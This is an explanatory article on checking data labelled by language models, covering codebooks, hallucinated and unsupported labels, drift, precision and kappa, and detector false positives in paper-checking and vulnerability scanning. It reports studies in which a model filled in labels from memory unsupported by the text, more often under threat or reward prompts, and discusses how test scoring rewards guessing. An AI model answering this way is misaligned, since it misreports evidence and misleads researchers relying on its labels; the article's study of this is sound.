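# Why data labelled by language models needs human validation: hallucinated labels, label drift and the design of review

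## How does a language model label a large dataset, and how are its labels checked?

Labelling a dataset means assigning a category to each item in it, such as "spam" to an email, "bug report" to a message from a software user, or "hate speech" to a post. Social scientists call this coding or annotation. People used to do nearly all of it by hand, following written rules, and the time this took limited the size of labelled datasets. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can now label items from written instructions, in some projects for less than a tenth of a cent each.

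*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing company Pinterest that processes over a million items a day, roughly a hundred times as many as human reviewers handled. People can read only a small sample of its output and have to infer from that sample how far to trust the rest.

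Language models do two jobs in such projects. An annotator model assigns each item one or more categories from a fixed list. A detector searches a collection of texts, called a corpus, and flags items it classifies as containing something specific, such as a breach of a platform's rules. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) separate these jobs in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of work on online abuse. In their account, models label examples for training other classifiers at one stage and flag live posts at another, before human review and auditing. Imran and Zaman (2026), in *OLAF*, warn that a model used as a filter can discard rare but important items, and that using a model for all the labelling exposes a study to hidden changes between model versions. They treat the model as a measuring instrument that researchers should test before relying on its results.

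### From the item to the released dataset

Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025) illustrate most of the steps in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, a study of English grammar that examines how the verb "consider" changed over two centuries. A script extracted 99,406 uses of the verb from a historical corpus of about 556 million words. Each item to be labelled was a line of text containing the verb and 15 words of context on each side. Text outside that window could not influence the label, so both authors read 300 lines to check that the window usually included the grammatical parts they needed.

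The next step is the codebook, a written list of categories with their definitions and the rules for applying them. Here the main category was the evaluative use of "consider", as in "They considered Lena the best swimmer", which excludes sentences like "Please consider all options". Under one rule, a use is evaluative if "to be" or "as" fits after the object without changing the meaning. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes the codebook as the main means of controlling quality once models do the labelling. It cites work in political science in which giving the model the codebook's full text, instead of only a category name, materially changed the validity of the labels.

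The prompt gives the model the codebook, usually with worked examples, instructions for borderline cases and a required answer format. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) asked a model to score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, without defining "specific". The model scored seven of ten conversations one point higher than the human expert did. In one of the seven, it justified its score partly by saying that the goal was measurable and actionable, which are different qualities from being specific. Revising the prompt eventually raised agreement on the paper's measure from 0.22 to 0.89.

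Gains of this kind need to be checked on fresh items, because a prompt tuned to one set of examples will look better on that set than elsewhere. Fang and colleagues therefore divide the human-labelled items into separate portions for developing prompts, choosing among them and estimating the chosen prompt's accuracy. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same separation to codebooks, with researchers looking for defects on a development set and testing their revisions on held-out items.

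A language model answers in text, so it may write the same score as "two" or "this conversation scores a 2". Many projects now enforce structured output, which requires each answer to fit a set form, such as a whole number from 0 to 2 and a sentence of reasoning. Dobi and colleagues collect a label, a reason and a confidence figure for each item. Imran and Zaman advise comparing such confidence figures with expert labels before using them to choose items for review. The number of items per request can also affect accuracy. Morin and Marttinen Larsson sent 100 lines at a time because, with 200, accuracy fell after about the hundredth.

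An ordinary program called a parser then extracts the label and checks that it has a permitted form. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study that used a model to extract facts from research papers, a failed check triggered up to two more runs. Parsers also make errors. For *MIRROR* (2026), a set of tests of how accurately models assess their own limits, one author audited 420 automatically labelled items and disagreed with 42 of the labels. In 40 of those cases, the error came from the software failing to extract the response properly, rather than from the model's judgement.

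The project stores each label with a record of its origin. Dobi and colleagues keep the versions of the model, the prompt and the policy with each output, so they can trace any published figure back to the labels it came from. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) describes a tool for interview research that also keeps the passages the model quoted to support its label, so a reader can check the label without rereading the whole transcript.

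People check the labels before the full run, after it, or both. Morin and Marttinen Larsson recommend at least three random samples beforehand, each with accuracy above 95%, and another sample afterwards that covers every decade and genre in proportion. For the later sample they use a standard formula:

n₀ = z²p(1 − p) / ME²

Here p is the expected accuracy, ME is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at 96% and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample from their 99,406 lines is about 1,450, after a small correction for the finite corpus. Their whole run of 143,933 classifications took 59 hours and cost about $104 in model fees, so reading the samples probably cost more.

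Reviewers check a sample of labels to estimate how many are wrong. Correcting the errors is a separate step, in which they remove false positives (items flagged or categorised wrongly) and move other items to the right category. When labellers disagree, another person or a discussion settles the disagreement, which is called adjudication. Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's suggestions, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. To guard against it, Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had their reviewer judge each item from its text alone before seeing the models' votes.

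Labelling errors are hard to withdraw once a dataset has been released, since other datasets may copy them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined benchmarks, the public test sets that developers use to compare models. They found that benchmark builders had copied some wrong labels unchanged from older datasets.

### Is it there, and which kind is it?

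A model labelling data can make errors of detection, about whether a thing is present, and errors of category, about which kind it is. In the "consider" study, the model first reduced 99,406 lines to the 44,527 it labelled as evaluative, then sorted those by grammatical form. The second prompt stated that every line was evaluative, so a non-evaluative line that had slipped through would get one of three forms, all of them wrong, and could only be corrected by deleting it.

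Labelling errors are concentrated among categories with similar definitions. Lambros and Wilson had three models sort 6,639 reports of security incidents involving language models into 20 categories, with an "out of scope" option for reports that fitted none. In the best categories, 93% of the assigned incidents belonged there. In the worst, a narrow category for weaknesses in how systems store text as numbers, only 13% did, largely because the models confused it with the similar category of tampering with data. Each such error adds a false positive to one category and leaves a case missing from the other.

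### Hallucinated labels

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in software built on language models, defines a hallucination as fluent, well-formed output that is unsupported by the model's input, by retrieved material or by the world. Researchers disagree about whether to include support from the world. *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factual error, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that the two differ because judging facts requires an outside authority, while hallucination can be tested internally, by checking whether the answer matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. This test suits labelling, where that evidence is the item and the codebook.

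One way an answer can fail is by using an out-of-list label, which is a label that the codebook does not contain. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that the largest model tested produced such labels for 100 of 39,172 examples, or 0.26%. Most looked sensible, such as "shipping-issue". A program can catch all of them by comparing each label with the codebook.

An unsupported label is one that is on the list of allowed labels but that nothing in the item justifies. For example, a category might cover judgements about how well a project's mentors performed, and the model might apply it to an email that only mentions a mentor. The label passes every format check, so finding the error requires comparing the email with the category's definition.

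Invented evidence is a quotation or stated fact that a model offers in support of a label but that does not appear in the item. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) answers a critic whose results implied that a model had fabricated all its quotations. Its author checked 21 of the 273 quotations in a new analysis and found all 21 word for word in the interviews. The sample was small and came from one dataset, and a genuine quotation can still fail to support its label.

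### Where label drift enters

Label drift is a change, over time or between processing stages, in what labels mean, how a labeller assigns them or how often they occur. It can happen when a provider updates a model without notice, or when somebody rewrites a codebook definition halfway through the labelling. Human labellers drift too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a person labelling 200 images whose labels were nearly perfect for about the first 120 and then got sharply worse.

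The labels can also shift when the model hasn't changed. The mix of incoming items may change while the right label for each stays the same, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls data drift. Or the right label itself may change, as when a harmless word becomes a coded insult, which is usually called concept drift. Changes in the model, the incoming text or the right labels can all shift the same curve on a chart. To isolate changes in the model, *Who Drifted* (2026) uses an anchor set, a fixed group of items with frozen human labels that the current model labels again at intervals. New kinds of incoming text don't affect the anchor set, so a shift in its scores suggests that the model has changed.

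### Precision, recall and prevalence

If 1% of the items in a corpus of 1,000,000 are true cases of what a detector is meant to find (a prevalence of 1%), the corpus contains 10,000 true cases. A detector that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 990,000 items produces 9,500 correct flags and 29,700 false ones.

Recall is the share of all true cases that the detector flagged, here 95%, with 500 cases missed. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 24% (9,500 of 39,200). About three in four flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only 3% of the items that are not cases. Using the number of flags as a count of cases would therefore give almost four times the true number.

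The cause is prevalence, as the general formula given in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes plain:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that the detector flags, here 3%. If half the items were true cases, the same detector would have a precision of 97%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, shows that for half of a tool's flags to be correct at 1% prevalence, the tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a non-case. The detector above is about 32 times as likely, and to reach 99 it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 3% to just under 1%.

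False positives are an even bigger problem when the target is rarer. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) repeats a calculation about finding texts in a rare language on the web. A classifier with 99% precision and recall on balanced test data might find 9,900 of 10,000 real documents, but a false-positive rate of 0.01% across 100 billion pages would add 10 million false ones.

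For the same reason, a good result on a test set may not carry over to a whole corpus. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 3,149 emails about open-source software projects with six categories. On a test set enriched with true cases, the model's F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 across categories. One of the researchers read 60 flagged passages per category from the full corpus and found that 8% to 54% were wrongly flagged, depending on the category. The researchers call this share the false-positive rate too, but it is one minus precision. In the million-item corpus, the same quantity would be 76%. The lower prevalence of true cases may not explain the whole gap, since the full corpus also contained kinds of argument that the test set had not prepared the researchers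 for.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who both answer "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, whatever their skill. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table compares the detector's decisions in the million-item corpus with the correct ones.

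| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 29,700 | 39,200 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 960,300 | 960,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Observed agreement is (9,500 + 960,300) / 1,000,000, or 97.0%. Chance agreement is the probability that both labels are yes (0.0392 × 0.01) plus the probability that both are no (0.9608 × 0.99), which comes to 95.2%. Kappa is therefore about 0.38, much lower than the observed agreement.

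Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one answer is almost absent. When Morin and Marttinen Larsson checked their context window, they agreed on 294 of 300 lines. They had made only six negative judgements between them, so they reported an adjusted statistic instead of kappa.

### The reference label

All these measures compare the model's labels with reference labels, which people set under a stated procedure and which are presumed correct. Dobi and colleagues validate their measurements against the majority vote of three human labels. Lambros and Wilson built a set of 1,200 incidents that a reviewer had adjudicated. Many researchers call such labels "gold" or "ground truth", but they are human decisions and can be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports substantial numbers of errors and ambiguities in two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, enough to compromise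 the tests that rely on them.

Human annotators often miss true cases. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what sentences reveal about their speakers, an expert rechecked items on which the human labels and a model had disagreed. The original annotators' precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but their recall was often around 0.5. Disputed items are harder than average, so recall over the whole collection was probably better. Still, if reviewers of the million-item corpus missed half of the 10,000 true cases, a flawless detector would appear to have a precision of 50%. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) similarly points out that once models are about as accurate as the labels used to test them, errors in the labels start to distort the results.

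Agreement among people does not prove that their labels are correct. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models apply 72 categories to teachers' messages to an AI assistant. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of labels, the people scored 0.52 with one another and only 0.30 with the models, which would usually be taken to mean that the models' labels were worse. An education researcher then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. When the researcher preferred one set, it was the human set 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within what chance could produce. For several categories, the researcher preferred the model's interpretation to the one the human labellers had agreed on. These comparisons rely on one expert's judgement, which could also be wrong.

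## When does a model give a label that the text does not support?

Labels outside the permitted list are easier to catch than labels the text does not support. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, engineers at eBay trained models on the company's list of 112 conversation topics. The largest model gave labels outside the list most often, in 0.26% of examples, compared with 0.11% and 0.14% for two smaller models with the same training. It also invented the widest variety of labels, 29 in all.

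A model may give labels outside the allowed list more often when it has only written instructions to follow. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to choose a speaker's emotion from eight options (joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation). Of the 2,100 answers, 46 (2.2%) named something else, such as "pride" or "sarcasm". The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5-mini and under 1% for two other models. The subject probably matters too, since English has far more than eight words for feelings. In a corpus of car features, only three labels in 10,928 records were outside the list.

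### Keeping answers on the list

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, choosing each from many candidates. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. If the codebook allows only "bug report" and "feature request", the model cannot write "complaint".

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models and found that constrained decoding raised the share of answers with the required form from between 79% and 93% to 100% for all five. It repaired errors such as a value of the wrong type or in the wrong place, but the models still made errors in following what the instructions meant.

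*The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the remaining problem "wrong answer, valid schema", meaning that an answer has the required form but is wrong. A strict form can add to this problem because small models sometimes need to write out intermediate steps, and the form leaves no room for them. According to the summary in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), strict forms lowered the accuracy of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. That paper also repeats the advice to report separately how many answers have a valid form, how many are correct, and how many have a valid form but are wrong.

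Forcing larger models to give structured answers seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) did this with ordinary language models in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, accuracy changed by less than a point. They also tested decision models, which return a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text. These models gave no invalid answers in 23,703 calls, but the leading commercial one, Jev, scored below the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points on a 100-point F1 scale.

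A model can choose a label from the list and still be wrong because the label's name does not convey the codebook's rules. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examined 34 test sets on which Jev did worse than the method in the original paper. In 18 of them, the main cause was a convention that the human annotators followed but the label's name did not express. For example, Jev took "Incitement to Violence" literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. A language model drafted these diagnoses and one of the researchers checked them, so the count of 18 is approximate.

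### How a repair can hide an error

Projects that let the model write labels freely need a rule for labels that are not on the list. In *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, Cory and Küpper (2026) label personal data in web traffic and replace an invalid label with the most similar valid one. A program turns each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the valid label whose embedding points in the direction closest to that of the invalid one. If the similarity is below a set threshold, the program discards the label or asks the model again. The eBay engineers also map the model's most frequent invented topics to the nearest valid topic or discard them.

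Mapping is harmless when it turns "Date of Birth" into "Date of birth", but the program compares only the labels, not the item being labelled, so it can't check whether the replacement fits. The most common invented label in Chun and colleagues' test was "sarcasm", which appeared ten times and was mapped to "disgust". Sarcasm is a way of speaking that can express many feelings. In one of their scenarios, a programmer has accidentally wiped out most of a day's work and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three human annotators chose sadness. If a model had labelled this scenario "sarcasm", the mapping would have recorded disgust.

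Once "sarcasm" has been mapped to "disgust", checking the labels against the codebook no longer reveals that the model gave an invalid answer. Chun and colleagues limited this problem by publishing their mapping table, and they mapped only 44 of 2,100 answers. A project that overwrites the original answers without keeping a record can't undo the change.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. Discarding the label may lose a true case, which lowers recall. Asking the model again at least makes it reprocess the item, but requires another request. Constrained decoding avoids the repair but can hide the same error more thoroughly, because a model that would have written "sarcasm" has to choose one of the eight emotions, leaving no trace of the misfit. Frequent out-of-list answers can also be evidence that the codebook lacks a category, which is a reason to count them before removing them.

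### Filling gaps from memory

Unsupported labels pass all of these checks. To count them, researchers need items whose correct labels they know in advance. Wang and Song (2026) wrote such items for *When the Text Is Silent*, using the names of famous people.

The researchers took 995 people with heavily viewed English Wikipedia biographies and looked up each person's occupation, age, country and gender in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names. Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for instance by describing a "58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada". Others contained no relevant facts and described only someone who had joined a community choir and practised every evening. The prompt told the model to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine".

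Each text also appeared with up to four control names. One shared the celebrity's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by one small edit, and one was an invented name for the same region and gender. Since the rest of the text was identical, any difference in the labels had to come from the name. Three models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, each answered 121,594 different prompts. In a separate test with the names alone, they recognised 93% to 99% of the celebrities.

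No model gave the label it remembered when the text contradicted what it had learned about a celebrity. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the occupation wrong in about 6% of the texts that only hinted at it, but its wrong answers did not match the celebrity's real occupation either.

When the text lacked the evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0% of the time with the celebrity's name and never with invented names. The gap between celebrity and invented names was 14.9 percentage points for age and 6.8 for country. Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for all three fields.

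These errors seem to come from memorised information about particular people. Luna labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment from a text in which she liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. Control names that shared only her first name or surname would not have had this effect, and names one edit away from a celebrity's had it only about 1% of the time. The occupation gap was 30.7 points for people who had drawn steady public attention over the year and 7.3 for those with a single month of fame. The errors are therefore concentrated on certain people, which makes them more harmful than the same number spread at random.

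### True of the celebrity, but still wrong

Luna gave celebrity names 359 labels for occupation, age or country that the text did not support. Of these labels, 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity.

The labels were still invalid because the codebook required them to reflect what the text revealed about the person in it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often local newspapers mention people's occupations. If the model fills in "musician" from memory, the dataset records a mention that never happened. The person in the article may also be someone else with the same name, which would make the label false as well as unsupported.

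A check against outside facts would miss nearly all of these errors. Comparing the 359 labels with Wikidata would flag only five, an apparent error rate of 1.4%, when the true rate was 100%. Human reviewers can make the same mistake if they recognise the name and do not look for the occupation in the text. A random sample may not help much, since most corpora contain few short texts about famous people. To find the error, a person or program must look for the words in the text that justify the label.

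Despite their clean record on other judgements, Claude and Gemini sometimes inferred gender from the name alone, as Luna did, although the prompt prohibited this. On texts with no evidence of gender, Luna answered "cannot determine" 68% of the time, Claude 86% and Gemini 93%. Wang and Song left gender out of their main comparison because the invented names also suggested gender.

Names also affected scores. Wang and Song asked the models to rate job applicants' leadership from 1 to 10, using notes that mentioned only hobbies. Gemini rated applicants with celebrity names 0.28 points higher than the others, who averaged 1.08. This difference held up in data set aside for confirmation, but Luna's increase of 0.22 points did not clearly hold up there. A model's memory of a celebrity may therefore influence its ratings even when it does not influence its category labels.

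The 17-point figure is not an estimate of the error rate in an ordinary corpus, because the texts were short and artificial, the names were very famous, and each model answered each prompt only once. Real documents usually contain more evidence and mention fewer famous people. However, Wang and Song counted only exact matches with the celebrity's recorded details, so they may have missed some labels that came from memory.

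### What the prompt changes

Wang and Song then added one sentence to the prompt, either a threat that experts would check the labels and the project would remove inaccurate annotators, or a promise of a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine". They also tested two safeguards, a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, and masking, which replaced the name with "[PERSON]". The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often Luna gave the celebrity's details than it did with invented names.

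| Field | Standard prompt | Threat | Reward | Reminder | Masked name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Age | 14.9 | 23.1 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Country | 6.8 | 16.6 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For occupation, the threat added 8.7 points and the reward 12.4, calculated from unrounded figures. The reward's effect is unsurprising, since it was offered for answers that the codebook forbade. The threat is more worrying because it resembles an ordinary request for care. Wang and Song attribute the threat's effect to Luna treating accuracy as truth about the world, and 97.6% of its unsupported labels under the threat were true of the celebrity. A prompt that demands accuracy should therefore define it as agreement with the text. Claude and Gemini stayed within 0.1 points of zero in every version.

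Both safeguards removed the problem for occupation, age and country, but the reminder made Luna less accurate on gender. In texts where a pronoun revealed the person's gender, the reminder lowered Luna's accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7%. Luna answered "cannot determine" in 11.2% of these texts, up from 8.0%.

Masking names raised gender accuracy to 100% for all three models, which then had only the pronouns to go on. Masking looks like the better choice where it is possible, but it depends on software that finds every name. It is useless when the project needs to identify the person, and it removes cues that a study of names and gender might need. Another option is to label each item with and without the name and compare the labels, which doubles the number of requests. This comparison flagged 1.6% to 12.5% of items, depending on the model, with false alarms on at most 1% of the texts that did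 support a label.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of why models answer when they should decline. Part of the explanation is that models learn patterns from a huge body of text during pretraining, but some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that has rarely seen the date will tend to produce a plausible false one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

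The researchers' account of later training fits Luna's labels better than this one, which does not explain them because Luna had the facts right. Developers use tests to refine and compare models, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

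OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the same research, shows how this distorts comparisons. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

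Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering has an expected score above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with 80% confidence would lose an average of one point by answering and should decline.

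For labelling, however, the scoring has to count a label as wrong when the text does not support it, even if the label is true. Luna's unsupported labels were true 98.6% of the time, so a rule that penalised only false labels would still have favoured giving them, even at a threshold of 90%. When unsupported labels count as wrong, "Cannot determine" is the correct label for an item with no evidence and earns the full point.

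The link between test scores and Luna's behaviour is an inference, because Wang and Song did not study how the models were trained. The reward and threat results fit the theory, since both incentives discouraged declining, but Claude and Gemini resisted them. Developers can evidently train models that withstand whatever pressure such tests create, at least in this task.

### What a "cannot determine" option changes

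If the list of labels has no option such as "not stated", a text that supports none of the labels has no correct answer. An annotator model that keeps to the list must then give an unsupported label, and constrained decoding forces it to keep to the list. Adding the option makes a correct answer possible, and Luna used it for 83% of the celebrity texts that gave no occupation.

An "Unknown" option can also lead a model to decline items it could have labelled. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third choice lowered average accuracy from 79.4% to 59.5%, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions. Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" had almost the same effect, and one model's output described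 "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Ling and colleagues conclude that declining is partly a habit that the extra option triggers. Their figures also show that the models' remaining answers were more accurate, a benefit they do not stress. The models answered about 65.5% of the questions and got 59.5% of the total right, so around 91% of their answers were correct, up from 79%. Wrong answers fell from about 21% of all questions to 6%. The models gave up many correct answers by declining, but they did not decline at random. The declined questions were harder than average, judging by the models' 66% score when they had to answer them.

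The effect may be smaller in annotation. Adding "Unknown" made little difference on most four-option multiple-choice tests, and in one model family the difference shrank as the models got larger. The questions also tested logic, requiring the model to infer answers that the text does not state. Still, the reminder in Wang and Song's study had a similar side effect on Luna's gender labels, so a project should check how often its model declines items that people can label.

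For most datasets, an unnecessary "cannot determine" is a better error than an unsupported label. A program can count the "cannot determine" answers and send them to a person, who can supply the missing labels. An unsupported label looks like any other label, so someone has to find it before correcting it. This preference may not hold when true cases are rare and nobody will read the declined items, because any of them could be a true case that the dataset loses.

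Instead of offering the extra option, a project can set aside every label whose confidence score falls below a threshold, but Ibrahim and Zaki found that how well this works depends heavily on the task. For types of figurative language, Jev's labels with at least 90% confidence were 97.5% accurate. For empathy in conversations between people seeking and giving support, Jev gave labels with at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items, and only 38% of those labels were correct, so a 90% threshold would have let most of its errors through.

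A more direct approach is to require evidence for each label. Cory and Küpper allow a label such as "email address" only if the message contains an actual address, so an empty field named "email" does not count. A further step extracts the address so that a program can search for it in the original message. In tests on artificial web traffic, the labelling step reached an F1 of about 0.99 on two lists of concrete kinds of data and 0.91 on a list of broader categories. The method suits labels that depend on a specific piece of text, but it would be harder to apply to a judgement such as whether a remark is sarcastic, where the evidence may be spread over a whole conversation.

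Whichever method a project chooses, some of its test items need to contain no evidence for any label. If every item has a clear answer, a model that never uses "cannot determine" can get a perfect score. Wang and Song recommend short texts with recognisable names, scored by people according to what the text contains.

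## How often do model detectors report things that are not there?

Detectors flag some items that contain nothing of interest, even though they can leave those items unflagged. The direct way to count these errors is to have people check every flag in a sample. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Err Is Human* for mistakes in published research papers.

### Checking 316 reported mistakes

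Their checker uses the language model GPT-5, which first reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table. In a second pass, it rechecks each reported mistake, drops the ones it now classifies as false and marks some of the rest as "substantive", meaning they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. A smaller model then assigns each mistake to one of four categories: table or figure, mathematics, cross-reference, or text. If a mistake fits two categories, a fixed order of precedence determines which one is used.

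The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two machine learning conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. To test the flags, they drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one substantive flag. Reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags in these papers, a precision of 83.2%. The other 53 were false positives that GPT-5's own second check had failed to remove.

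Some of the false flags came from unusual notation. One paper defined Z precisely as a vector of probabilities, but the checker reported that Z was not such a vector, probably because papers in that field normally use Z for something else. A learned convention seems to have overridden what the text stated, which no model's memory did in the celebrity-name test.

Other false flags came from the software that converted the PDFs to text. In one paper, it dropped a square root sign, so the checker read a correct rate of 1/√n as 1/n. In another, it lost an algorithm's indentation, and the checker attached an "else" to the wrong condition. A reviewer can spot these errors by opening the original page, but a better language model would not have fixed either input.

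Measuring recall is harder because nobody has a full list of the mistakes in a published paper. Bianchi and colleagues therefore made three copies of each of five of their own papers and planted six new errors in every copy, 90 in all. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60.0% of them. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

Precision and recall together give a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes:

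true cases ≈ flags × precision / recall

The estimate for the average paper is 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes. The checker reports some mistakes that do not exist, but it misses a larger number of real ones. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as natural ones, which may not be true.

The 83.2% precision estimate also has weaknesses. The researchers who built the checker also reviewed its flags, and they could read its explanation of each one. The sample included only papers with a substantive flag, about 27% of the 2,500, and precision could be higher or lower in the rest. With 316 flags, the margin of error is about four percentage points, and it is wider if flags in the same paper tend to be right or wrong together.

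### Wrong flags and wrongly flagged items

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet access to web search and had it look for invented names, dates and citations in text. In one test, they planted 904 factual errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The model found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details the researchers had left unchanged.

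That 15.8% is a share of all correct details, so it can't be compared with the 16.8% of Bianchi and colleagues' flags that were wrong. If half the details in a text were invented, about 84% of the flags from Obeso and colleagues' detector would be correct, but if one in ten were invented, only about 36% would be.

### Flaws in software

Security firms have checked a much larger set of flags. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then assessed 1,752 of these by trying to reproduce each flaw and rating its severity again.

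| Result of the human check | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

According to Anthropic's public dashboard, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings by November 2026, or about a sixth. They confirmed 6,009 of these (94.2%) and rejected 367. The rate may differ for the remaining candidates if the reviewed ones were not typical.

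The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, got a much worse result. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) recounts that a report produced with Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team accepted one. They classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives, because those three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

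A later batch had similar results. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, reports that curl determined that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. The reports came from a scanning service that leaves maintainers to check its findings.

Rejection rates of 6% to 9% from the security firms and 56% from curl can both be accurate. Few projects have been tested as much as curl, so it probably has few flaws left, and a detector's precision falls when real flaws are rarer. The firms and the maintainers also judge different things. A firm that reproduces a problem has shown that the behaviour exists, while maintainers must also decide whether it violates a guarantee of their software. Curl's three false positives were real behaviour that the project does not count as a vulnerability.

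VulnCheck also questions how the 94.2% figure accounts for the 1,654 findings that Anthropic has marked as duplicates and the 419 it has withdrawn. A duplicate describes a real flaw, so it is not a false positive, but it would still inflate a count of flaws. Anyone using a detector to count things needs to remove duplicates as a separate step.

### Finding a case and naming its kind

In the security firms' review, the model overrated the severity of a real flaw three times as often as it reported a flaw that was not there. Software maintainers disagreed with its ratings even more. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

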